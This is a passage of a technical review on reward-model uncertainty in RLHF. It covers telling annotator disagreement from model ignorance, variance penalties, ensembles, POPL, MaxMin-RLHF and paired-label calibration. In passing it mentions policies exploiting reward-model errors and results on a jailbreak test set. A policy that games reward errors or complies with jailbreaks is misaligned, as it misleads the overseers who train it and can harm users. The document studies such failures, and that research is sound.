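A variance penalty may undermine even a good compromise. Suppose the admissions assistant gives its usual advice and adds one sentence telling students from low-income families to look up the Pell Grant. The addition is worth 9 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −0.2 to the others, who only have to skip a line. The mean is 1.64 and the variance 13.5, so subtracting half the variance gives −5.1. A policy trained on this score would favour leaving the sentence out, which scores 0. The exact formula from Hahami and colleagues gives about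 0.02 at β = 1, so including the sentence is only slightly better than omitting it. Developers who want several views in an answer should therefore avoid a penalty that counts strong approval from a minority as a risk.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

Developers can also give the reward model the missing information, such as who is asking or which instruction the annotator followed. The jailbreak experiment suggests how much this could help. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, and the one trained only on helpfulness labels was 72.6% accurate on ordinary requests. Perfectly sorting harmful prompts from ordinary ones and using the right model for each would beat the 0.01 quantile on both measures. A real classifier would make some mistakes, since jailbreaks often disguise what the user wants. Siththaranjan and his co-authors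 agree that developers could train separate models and combine them, but recommend the quantile when nobody recorded the objective, for example because annotators interpreted the instructions differently.

Conditioning the reward on the user makes sense for taste, because each person can have the length and style they like. It makes less sense for safety, because a user who likes harmful answers shouldn't get more of them, particularly if they would harm someone else.

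Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for the groups without any record of who belongs to which. Their method, POPL, keeps a large set of candidate reward functions and selects among them as follows:

1. Put all the human comparisons in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that rank the first pair as the annotator did. If none do, keep them all.
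3. Repeat with the next comparison until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out.
4. Shuffle the comparisons again and select another candidate, until the new set is full.
5. Add small random changes to the selected candidates and start again.

When two comparisons contradict each other, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes precedence. Over many shuffles, the method selects some candidates that fit one group and some that fit another. These candidates are Pareto-optimal, which here means that no other candidate in the set satisfies all the same comparisons plus at least one more.

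On the artificial problem that Siththaranjan's team had used, where the two halves of the population disagree about alternatives above 0.8, POPL recovered a suitable reward function for each half. Finding the right function for a group required only comparisons from that group equal to 2% of the training set. On the 187 jailbreak pairs, averaging the scores of all the candidate reward functions led to harmful choices in 17.6% of pairs, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Using the 10th percentile of the scores instead reduced harmful choices to 15.0% and helpfulness accuracy to 65.7%. The categorical model made harmful choices in 13.4% of pairs, only three pairs fewer, so the test can't separate the two methods. POPL adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model and takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

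Its theory assumes that annotators never make mistakes. If they do, a candidate may survive because it fits a mistaken label, even though no one in the population has the preferences it represents. The random search also doesn't use gradients, the usual way to train neural networks, and the paper doesn't establish when the selected candidates are Pareto-optimal among all possible reward functions.

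### Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also specify what the policy should do once the groups are known. They prove that a single reward function must misrepresent a group by at least an amount that grows with how distinctive its preferences are and with 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the population. This minimum error is four times as large for a group with 20% of the population as for an equally distinctive group with 80%.

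They use expectation-maximization to find the groups, alternating between assigning annotators to groups and fitting a reward function to each group. The policy then maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. In one of their experiments, a majority wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted short ones. A policy trained with a single reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored the preference for short ones. They report that maximizing the worst-off group's reward did better, both with GPT-2 and with a 7-billion-parameter model.

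But it's hard to tell from comparisons which group is worst off. In the Pell Grant example, if the policy includes the information with probability p, the average reward is 10p for low-income students and −p for high-income students. High-income students are worse off whenever p > 0, so the best choice is p = 0. If we subtract 10 from every reward for low-income students to reflect that they have more to lose, their average becomes 10p − 10, and the worst-off group does best at p = 10/11, about 91% (ignoring the KL penalty). The subtraction changes none of the predicted comparisons, so no amount of comparison data would show which policy is right, and developers have to decide how to compare the groups.

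*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the groups' losses instead of their rewards. The loss measures how poorly the policy predicts a group's choices, and it doesn't change when a constant is added to all the rewards. However, a group of careless annotators will have a high loss whatever the policy does, and could end up dominating the training. The authors warn that focusing on the worst-off group can harm average performance, and propose to minimize

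(1 − χ) × weighted average of the groups' losses + χ × highest group loss

where χ, between 0 and 1, sets how much priority the worst-off group gets.

### Leaving contested pairs out

The simplest alternative is to leave contested pairs out of training. Zhang et al. suggest using a distributional reward model to find these pairs and then removing them or treating them separately. Removal gives the policy no direct signal about the contested prompt, so its behaviour there depends on the starting model and on what it learns from other prompts. A penalty, by contrast, pushes the policy towards bland answers.

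Removing every diverging pair would discard 39% of MultiPref. Removing only those with significant preferences on both sides would discard 11%, but the available detectors would miss most of them and flag many pairs that people agree about. Developers would also lose the best evidence of what minorities want. If they removed every comparison about the Pell Grant, the policy would never learn that some students need it.

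I don't count Lou and colleagues' filter as a test of this idea. It keeps the half of the training pairs with lower uncertainty, so it may discard unfamiliar answers as well as contested ones.

### How automated judges treat these alternatives

Developers often compare policies by asking another language model which answer is better. Zhang's team tested a widely used judge on pairs that people had already labelled. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner instead of a tie.

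| Annotators' opinions of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs where annotators disagreed as about pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was a little less decisive when they disagreed, except when both sides had significant preferences. Declaring a winner isn't always a mistake. A judge that picks the answer three out of four annotators prefer is following the majority, but its verdict doesn't show that a quarter of users would be unhappy.

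The judge also tends to favor certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed about two refusals, it chose those that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and those that plainly stated an inability to comply 22% of the time. On the WildBench prompts that the researchers' reward model rated most divisive, the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied to the one that refused. On six of the underspecified prompts, one of the models asked for clarification, and the response that asked lost five times.

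The judge scored clarifying questions lower than answers covering several interpretations (6.94 against 8.48), but it rated only a single reply, so its scores left out the better answer that a question might have led to. Ratings from annotators who see only the next turn have the same limitation.

Answers that present several views don't always score higher either. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to present multiple perspectives and evaluated them on a 60-question benchmark. The benchmark's judge predicts, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well an answer represents a particular user. Answers that took one side often scored higher than those that presented several, so the paper rewrote the judge's instructions. It treats the result as a separate evaluation because scores under the old and new instructions aren't comparable.

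A policy that handles disagreement well can therefore look worse than one that confidently picks a side. Zhang and his co-authors recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, which stops the judge from marking such a policy down but hides its advantage. Evaluators could measure that advantage by letting the conversation continue for another turn, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did, and checking whether each user got what they wanted.

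## Does each uncertainty signal measure disagreement, ignorance or both?

Clarifying questions and separate rewards for separate groups help when people disagree, but they do little when the prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A penalty is reasonable in that second case. A developer who sees a high uncertainty value therefore needs to know its cause. Papers on reward models usually treat a variance head as a measure of disagreement and the spread of an ensemble's scores as a measure of ignorance. In tests, each signal has responded to both disagreement and ignorance.

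### Five signals on two prompts

The three reward models from the earlier example each predict a mean of 1 and a variance of 3 for the answer in favour of the car ban. For an answer to an unfamiliar prompt, each predicts a variance of 1/3, but their means are −1, 1 and 3. The table gives five signals that developers could calculate from these numbers. The overlap also requires other answers for comparison, which are assumed to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

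| Signal | Contested prompt | Unfamiliar prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance head of one model | 3 | 1/3 |
| Variance of the three means | 0 | 8/3 |
| Largest gap between two models' means | 0 | 4 |
| Largest predicted variance among the three | 3 | 1/3 |
| Overlap with other answers, from one model | 0.68 | 0.65, 0.65 or 0.02 |

The signals in the first two rows behave as expected in theory. Lou and colleagues train three copies of their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) with different random seeds and use the signals in the third and fourth rows. They describe the largest predicted variance, a rule from reinforcement learning with fixed datasets, as capturing both kinds of uncertainty. Here it misses the unfamiliar prompt because it ignores the predicted means. It would detect the prompt only if the variance heads became inaccurate on unfamiliar text and at least one of them predicted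 a high variance.

In URM, each model samples its scores from its predicted distribution. If the largest gap is computed from those samples, it measures disagreement as well as ignorance, because three models that agree perfectly about the contested prompt will still differ by 2.9 on average. The gap also grows with ensemble size. When scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it averages 1.7 for three models and 3.1 for ten, so a threshold tuned on one ensemble won't suit a bigger one.

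The overlap measure of the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) needs only one model, so its result for the unfamiliar prompt depends on which of the three models a developer has. The model that scores the answer at 3 gives it an overlap of 0.02, so the penalty would barely reduce the score that a policy is most likely to exploit.

### How disagreement gets into an ensemble's spread

The zero for the contested prompt assumes unlimited labels. When labels are limited, disagreement among people makes each model's estimate of the mean less precise. If annotators rate an answer n times and the ratings have variance s², their average has variance s²/n. Twenty ratings of the car-ban answer leave a variance of 3/20, or 0.15, in the estimated mean, while twenty ratings of an answer whose ratings have a variance of 1/3 leave 0.017. This uncertainty is epistemic, since more ratings would remove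 it. But the contested answer needs nine times as many ratings to reach the same precision, and with the same number of ratings, a penalty on the variance of the means will be nine times as large for it.

Comparisons work differently. Suppose n annotators compare A with B, and each prefers A with probability p. The share who choose A then has variance p(1 − p)/n. Bradley-Terry converts a share into a reward gap by

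gap = log(p / (1 − p))

The slope of this formula is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in the share becomes an error in the gap that is 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. Multiplying the variance of the share by the square of the slope gives

variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p))

The table uses 20 comparisons.

| Share who prefer A | Reward gap | Variance of the estimated gap | Variance of the estimated share |
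|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.0105 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.0045 |

On the reward scale, the evenly split pair looks the most certain. If one more of the 20 annotators prefers A, the estimated reward gap rises by 0.20 when 10 already preferred it and by 0.75 when 18 did. The order reverses on the probability scale, because the share of annotators who prefer A is harder to estimate precisely when they are divided.

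A penalty acts on rewards, so an ensemble trained on comparisons would tend to give a larger penalty to pairs that people agree about than to pairs they disagree about (0.28 against 0.10 at λ = 0.5). An ensemble trained on ratings would give the larger penalty to pairs that people disagree about. Both penalties would be called epistemic uncertainty, but both would depend on how much people disagree.

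The derivation makes two simplifications. First, it fits each pair separately, from that pair's own labels. A real reward model learns about a pair mostly from similar pairs, so n becomes the number of labels on pairs that the network treats as similar. Fitting pairs separately also fails near unanimity. At p = 0.9, all 20 annotators will choose A about 12% of the time, which makes the estimated gap infinite. Second, the derivation assumes that every model in the ensemble gets a fresh sample of labels, whereas Coste and colleagues gave all five of their models the same labels.

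The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* uses a computational shortcut that removes the direct influence of disagreement on its uncertainty. The method keeps a pretrained network fixed, fits only a final linear layer to the comparisons, and calculates how tightly the data determine that layer's weights. In the full calculation, each comparison counts in proportion to p(1 − p), the same factor as in the derivation. These factors change whenever the layer does, and updating them takes a lot of computation when new labels keep arriving, so *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves them out. The uncertainty then depends only on which answers annotators compared and how often. Apart from a small effect of the starting assumptions, n comparisons of one pair give a variance of 1/n whether annotators split evenly or nine to one.

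### Two ensembles in practice

Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on 46,000 prompts labelled by a gold model, once with clean labels and once with a random 25% of the labels wrong. At the start of policy training, the variance among the five scores was much higher with the noisy labels, though the amount of data was the same.

The formula for separately fitted pairs predicts the opposite on the reward scale. A likely reason is that the networks went through the data five times and partly memorized the wrong labels, each in its own way. The variance then grew about two and a half times as a policy trained against the average score, and almost three times in the run with clean labels. An ensemble's spread thus rises both with inconsistent labels and as the answers move away from the training data.

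Some of the spread may reflect neither disagreement nor ignorance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter network with the same preference data. The variance among their scores ranged from 3 to 14, which the paper attributes to limited data and the randomness of training. These variances are large, since a gap of 2 between two scores means an 88% preference for the higher-scored response.

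Part of the variance may come from arbitrary offsets between the heads. Comparisons train a linear head only on the difference between two answers' features, so a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out, and its weight stays at its random starting value unless training also shrinks the weights. More comparisons within prompts would not remove this part of the variance.

### What a variance head learns

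A variance head learns from the ratings or votes in its training data, and on familiar kinds of text its output should approach the spread of those labels. On an unfamiliar answer its output could be high or low, because the training data has no label for such an answer that would correct it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes a typical head, which takes a weighted sum x of the network's internal features and computes the variance as log(1 + exp(x)) to keep it positive. An unfamiliar answer could produce a sum of 3, which gives a variance of 3.05, or a sum of −3, which gives 0.05.

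Lou and colleagues nevertheless found that URM's variance was much larger on unfamiliar data than on HelpSteer2, its training set. For the unfamiliar data they used multiplication problems, since language models are known to be bad at them, and chose the numbers at random so that the problems would probably not appear in any training data. The predicted distributions for these problems were nearly flat. The largest gap and the largest variance in the ensemble of three also rose.

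Their appendix lists three multiplications, such as 233 × 6,124 = 1,426,892, and three HelpSteer2 items. All three products are correct, and anyone can check them with a calculator. So the head's wide distributions for the multiplications must reflect something other than the disagreement it was meant to measure.

The test doesn't show that variance heads predict higher variance on unfamiliar inputs in general. The HelpSteer2 items came from the training set, and Lou's team picked ones with consistent scores, so they were unusually easy as well as familiar. The multiplications also differ from them in form. If HelpSteer2's annotators gave terse answers very mixed ratings, for example, the head might have learned to predict a wide spread for any bare number, familiar or not.

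A similar problem affects the labels that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds to set the unit of the variance. Each answer gets two labels, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high one. If an answer exceeds a threshold of −1 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 16%, its quality must have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

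In the experiments, however, the labels came from an external reward model or a language model acting as judge, which gave each answer one score. An answer that scores 0.4 is always above −1 and below 1. The network gives probabilities between 0 and 1 only because it can't predict the external score exactly from the text. The votes in the comparisons still reflect people's disagreement, but the anchors set its scale according to how hard the external score is to predict.

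### PURM and reversed labels

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct tests of a single measure against both kinds of uncertainty. To imitate disagreement, they trained PURM on datasets in which they had swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the comparisons. Its uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell again. This is the right pattern, because a dataset with every label reversed consistently prefers the originally rejected answers.

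Two baselines showed no such pattern. One was an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models, with uncertainty measured as the standard deviation of their scores. The other was BRME (Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles), a network with several heads that each output a variance.

A model could pass this test without learning any variance. Suppose a plain Bradley-Terry model gives two answers a score gap of 2, and we attach a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The overlap between the two distributions is 0.61. If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the share that favor the better answer drops from 88% to 69%, the gap shrinks to 0.8 and the overlap rises to 0.92. With half of the labels reversed, the gap is 0 and the overlap is 1. As more labels are reversed, the gap grows back to 2 in favor of the worse answer and the overlap falls back to 0.61. The overlap changes only because the means change.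 Sun's team calculated overlaps only for PURM. For the baselines they used the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores and the variances from BRME's heads, so the difference in results may come more from the measure than from the models.

By the derivation for separately fitted pairs, a Bradley-Terry ensemble should move the other way, because the variance of the estimated gap drops from about 9.5/n to 4/n as the share falls from 88% to 50%.

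Passing the reversal test also would not show that a model can find contested prompts. The reversal affects every kind of prompt equally, so a model can pass by becoming less sure about everything. To detect a contested prompt, it must assign more uncertainty to that prompt than to others in the same dataset, from the text alone. A model that gave every answer the same uncertainty, and raised it as the labels got noisier, would pass the reversal test but have an AUROC of 0.5 at finding divided pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tested detection within a dataset, a mean-and-variance model trained on comparisons alone scored only slightly above 0.5.

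Randomly reversed labels also resemble the mistakes of careless annotators much more than differences in taste. No feature of a prompt predicts which labels are reversed, whereas real disagreement is usually related to what the prompt asks or how the answers differ.

### PURM on unfamiliar topics

To test epistemic uncertainty, Sun and colleagues compared the chat questions in RewardBench, which they treated as familiar, with five other datasets. Two contained mathematics problems, one contained legal questions, one was in Chinese and one was in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on all five than on the chat questions. Each of the two baselines gave about the same uncertainty on the chat questions as on the other datasets.

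PURM's uncertainty for a dataset is the average overlap between its answers' score distributions, so it depends on how much the mean scores vary. If every score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average overlap is 1 when all the answers have the same mean and 0.57 when half have a mean of 1 and half have a mean of −1. RewardBench's chat section pairs clearly better answers with clearly worse ones, and PURM ranks 96.4% of the pairs correctly, so their scores must be well separated. Lower separation on legal or Japanese text could mean that the model can't judge it or that the answers are about equally good.

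Topic is only a rough guide to what the model doesn't know. PURM ranks 96.3% of pairs correctly on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers programming and mathematics, the same share as in the chat section. On a set of harder chat questions it ranks 50.2% correctly, which is about chance. If the overlap tracked what the model can't judge, it should be highest on these hard chat questions, even though they look familiar. Sun's team did not publish that comparison. It would be a more useful test than foreign languages, because policies trained on English chat prompts mostly produce English chat answers.

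### Four methods side by side

Published tests of a new uncertainty method tend to compare it with one or two others, on the authors' own setup. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, trained four methods under the same conditions, all of them meant to measure epistemic uncertainty:

- 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- 8 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the whole model
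- a single model that scores each answer 20 times with different internal features randomly switched off
- the Bayesian linear head

The paper used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested the results on RewardBench. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score is roughly the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, adjusted to give some weight to accuracy. If a model is confident in 40 of its 100 correct predictions and 2 of its 10 wrong ones, the score before the adjustment is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

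The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings but fell behind the small scoring networks on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general-purpose model. This fits the idea that an estimate of ignorance is limited by the features it is computed from, since a network that represents two different answers in the same way cannot detect that one of them is new. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

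The comparison gives little evidence about contested prompts. Every RewardBench pair has one answer that counts as better, so a method gains nothing by being unsure where people disagree, and it loses points if it is unsure about a pair it happens to rank correctly. The paper also left out policy training so that differences between training algorithms would not obscure the results.

### Changing disagreement and data separately

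A clean test would vary how much people disagree with the amount of data fixed, then vary the amount of data with the disagreement fixed, and record each signal at every setting. Depeweg and colleagues came close to this with small artificial problems in which noise and data density varied across inputs. For reward models, the closest experiment seems to be by Coste and colleagues, who varied both the share of wrong labels and the size of the training set. They reported the ensemble's variance for the two noise levels, but for the different training set sizes they reported only the quality of the resulting answers.

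Evidence from image recognition is a partial substitute. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing* (2026) studied a model that classifies the emotion on a face and gives separate aleatoric and epistemic scores, using a dataset in which several people had labeled each picture. Unfamiliar pictures had mostly high epistemic scores, as intended. But the epistemic score also tended to rise with people's disagreement about ordinary faces. Its rank correlation with that disagreement was 0.586, compared with 0.657 for the aleatoric score. The epistemic score identified the faces people disagreed about most with an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.897 for the aleatoric score.

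The aleatoric score detects disagreement better than the epistemic score, but the difference, though statistically solid, is small. The epistemic score may also track disagreement because ambiguous faces are harder to learn from, as the formula for ratings suggests, and perhaps also because they are rarer. If reward models behave the same way, a developer who replaces a penalty on predicted variance with one on ensemble spread will still penalize contested answers, though probably less.

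## How can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The usual signals respond to both disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), so switching from one signal to another does not separate them. Researchers have instead tried four methods: splitting the predictions of several models into two parts, collecting more than one label for each item, giving the model the context it was missing, and adding data to see which part of the uncertainty shrinks. Only the first method works with the datasets that most developers already have, but its results are the hardest to check.

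### Splitting the predictions of several models

When several distributional reward models score the same answer, the law of total variance splits the variance of the reward into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A similar calculation works for votes. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how hard an outcome is to predict. If an annotator prefers A with probability p, the entropy of the vote is

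H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a split of nine to one has 0.47 bits, and a unanimous vote has 0. Now let several reward models each predict the probability for the same pair of answers. Then

mutual information = H(average probability) − average of the models' H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next vote. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. The difference is the epistemic part, which equals the average amount we would learn from one vote about which model is right.

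| | Every model gives 0.5 | Half give 0.1, half give 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.53 bits |

When every model gives 0.5, they all predict that the population is evenly divided, so another vote can't favour one model over the rest. When half give 0.1 and half give 0.9, at least half are badly wrong, and a few votes will show which ones.

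Neither part is quite what a reward penalty needs. The average entropy is 1 bit for two interchangeable answers and also for two answers that divide people into opposing camps. Predicting a distribution of rewards doesn't separate these cases. *RewardUQ* shows that a spread in the rewards smooths the logistic curve, so the predicted preference approaches 0.5 as the spread grows, whatever the means are. The average entropy therefore still mixes disagreement with close calls. To find contested answers, developers have to split the variance of the rewards instead, which relies on variance heads that comparisons determine poorly.

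Mutual information can also be low when the models agree on the winner but disagree about the size of its lead. Suppose one model puts A ahead by 3 points and another puts it ahead by 9. They predict that 95% and 99.99% of annotators prefer A, so the mutual information is only 0.02 bits. But the variance of the two gaps is 9, and at β = 1 a policy trained on the second model would favour A about 400 times more strongly than one trained on the first. For the models that give 0.1 and 0.9, the gaps are −2.2 and 2.2, which have a lower variance of 4.8 but a much higher mutual information of 0.53 bits. Mutual information measures how much an annotator's vote would reveal about which model is right, so it can miss errors in the size of the reward, which a penalty has to guard against.

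### Choosing which pairs to label

Mutual information is better used to decide which pairs to label next. Developers often have far more unlabelled pairs than they can pay annotators to label. Depeweg and colleagues found on small problems that the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which mutual information measures, is a better guide than the total. It leaves out the pairs on which people will disagree however many of them vote.

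Gleave and Irving tried this rule on language reward models in 2022 and found no gain over random selection. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to poor uncertainty estimates and the selection of pairs in batches. The rule scores each pair as if the model were retrained after every label, but in practice developers send out pairs in large batches. Many of the highest-scoring pairs are then near copies of each other, and labelling one of them would have been enough.

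Their own method works as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns every prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. An ensemble of small networks, with a few million parameters each, learns from the pairs labelled so far.
3. The ensemble gives each unlabelled pair a mutual information score.
4. Each pair gets a bonus if its prompt lies far from its neighbours and few of them are in the training set.
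5. The method picks the pair with the highest sum, lowers the bonus of its neighbours, and repeats until the batch is full.
6. Annotators label the batch, and the ensemble starts again.

On human preferences between summaries, the method needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection for Reddit posts and 68% fewer for news articles. It also beat other selection rules based on the ensemble's uncertainty alone. These results are indirect evidence that mutual information identifies uncertainty that labels can remove, but the bonus accounts for part of the gain. The bonus depends only on where the prompts lie, so disagreement among annotators can't affect it.

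The split needs only ordinary comparisons, and an ensemble takes little compute if the language model is kept frozen. But the estimates fail when all the models make the same mistake. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Bayesian split has a clear meaning only if the true pattern is among those the model can represent, which developers can rarely test. In a small example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues trained an ensemble on many samples from a curve that varied too fast in places for the networks to follow. The networks learned nearly the same wrong curve, so the ensemble's variance was low where its error was large.

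### Two labels on the same item

Without further assumptions, no amount of data with one label per input can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a 50% chance of needing a cast to a large set of X-ray scans it can't tell apart. Doctors might be divided over every scan (aleatoric uncertainty), or half of the scans might clearly need a cast and half clearly not (epistemic uncertainty). With one label per scan, half of the labels would be "cast" in either case.

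A second, independent label for each scan shows which kind of uncertainty is present, and the same holds for pairs of answers. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 that people prefer answer A for each pair in a large group. Either people split evenly on every pair, or 10% prefer A on half of the pairs and 90% prefer A on the other half.

| Two annotators' votes | Even split on every pair | Mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 |
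|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Both prefer B | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One each | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If a share p of people prefer A, two independent annotators both choose A with probability p². In the mixture, where p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, this probability averages (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41. Subtracting 0.25, the square of the average share, leaves 0.16, the variance of the true shares. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance between each true share and the predicted 0.5. For the even split, the same calculation gives 0.

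Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. The network learns to predict both labels for an item together, so it also gives a probability for the second label once the first is known. They call the use of the first label "cheating". If people really are evenly split, the first vote says nothing about the second. In the mixture, a first vote for A raises the probability of a second one from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The epistemic variance is then

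P(A) × [P(second vote is A, given that the first was A) − P(A)] = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

They prove, without assuming anything about the true pattern, that if the predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies, this variance equals the average squared error of the predicted share. It follows that for at least 95% of items, the true share lies within √(variance/0.05) of the prediction. To locate the share within 10 percentage points with the same 95% guarantee, a developer would need a variance of 0.0005 or less, which is a strict requirement.

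They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, 10,000 small pictures each labelled by at least 50 people, so the true share of people choosing each label was known almost exactly. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual error. The last two rows use label pairs. SNGP is a network design meant to measure how far an input lies from the training data.

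| Method | Estimate | Actual | Estimate, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network predicting a distribution over distributions | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Label pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Label pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

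The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The estimates from label pairs rose with the error, and the better of the two networks named the pictures as accurately as the ensemble. The other methods also trained on two labels per picture, but as separate examples, so the gain comes from using them as pairs. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier proofs that many methods that predict a distribution over distributions give the network no incentive to report its uncertainty faithfully, which fits the poor result for that approach.

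### Who gives the second label?

The calculation counts uncertainty about anything the two labels share but the model can't see as epistemic. In another of Johnson's experiments, expert players cross a frozen lake and always know which patch is unsafe, while the model sees the patch only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair come from the same lake, so uncertainty about the hidden patch counts as epistemic. That makes sense, because the model would do better if it could see the patch.

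Developers who collect preference labels in pairs choose what the two labels share, such as the annotator. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students prefer the answer about essays. Two different students both choose it with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so the variance is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 and the whole split counts as disagreement. If one student votes twice and answers consistently, both votes go to the essay answer with probability 0.8, and the variance is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. The student's income now counts as information the model lacks. A developer who wants to separate disagreement from missing information therefore needs two different annotators. Pairs of votes from the same annotator help separate accidental errors from stable preferences.

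The two labels also have to be independent, which isn't true in some datasets. HelpSteer2 at first kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each sample. If five people vote for A or B, at least three always agree, so the three remaining labels are always identical. When opinion on a question is evenly divided, the calculated variance is therefore 0.25, the largest possible, and a contested question looks like complete ignorance. A penalty on this variance would fall on the answers that developers wanted to spare.

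Pair prediction also has trouble with unfamiliar text. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters to answer questions about the digits of π and calculated a confidence score that can't exceed 1 if the model is calibrated. In rare cases the score was about 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was malformed. A reward model would predict pairs of votes, which are much simpler than pairs of sentences, but it would still have to read the policy's answers, and a policy that exploits reward errors may well write unusual text.

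Paired labels can also check an uncertainty estimate that comes from somewhere else. Let q be the predicted share who prefer A, and let y₁ and y₂ be two independent votes, each 1 for A and 0 for B. The average of

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

over many items is the average squared error of q, because the random parts of the two votes cancel. Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the variance that a method claims and use the average to correct the claim. For a group of pairs with q = 0.5, each product is either 0.25 or −0.25. With 100 pairs, the average has a standard error of about 0.025, enough to distinguish an even split (0) from the mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 (0.16). So one or two hundred votes can tell ignorance from disagreement for a group, though two votes on a single pair say very little about that pair.

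### More labels per item

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels. Their predictor outputs a mixture for each item, for example "half of the items like this one have a true share of 0.1 and half have 0.9". They call the predictor higher-order calibrated if the true shares among all items that get the same prediction follow that mixture. They prove that such a predictor's aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those items, and that its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of their true shares from the mean share. Both results hold on average over a group, not for each item.

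A developer can add this to an existing model without retraining it by grouping held-out items by the model's prediction, collecting k independent labels for each item, and using the observed vote counts in each group as the group's mixture. The number of labels needed per item depends on the measure of uncertainty. The measure 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for nine to one, requires only the averages of p and p², so two labels per item are enough. Entropy needs more, and the number grows quickly with the precision required.

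The number of items needed grows too. To estimate the distribution of vote counts in one group to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 1,000 items with two yes-or-no labels each. With four labels on a five-point scale, as in MultiPref, it requires about 10,000 items per group, which is all of MultiPref. These are cautious upper bounds and fewer items will often be enough, but a dataset of that size could still support only a coarse grouping.

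On CIFAR-10H, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per picture, and using more than two clearly helped. The pictures with the most epistemic uncertainty were mainly taken from odd angles or closely cropped, but people recognised them easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, though a few looked clear and still divided the annotators.

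With a fixed budget, collecting two labels for every pair halves the number of pairs that can be labeled. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to balance the number of pairs against the number of labels per pair. Developers who only want to check or correct a model's uncertainty need double labels only for the held-out items. An automated judge could supply as many labels as they like, but its variation between runs may not resemble the variation among people.

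### Supplying the missing context

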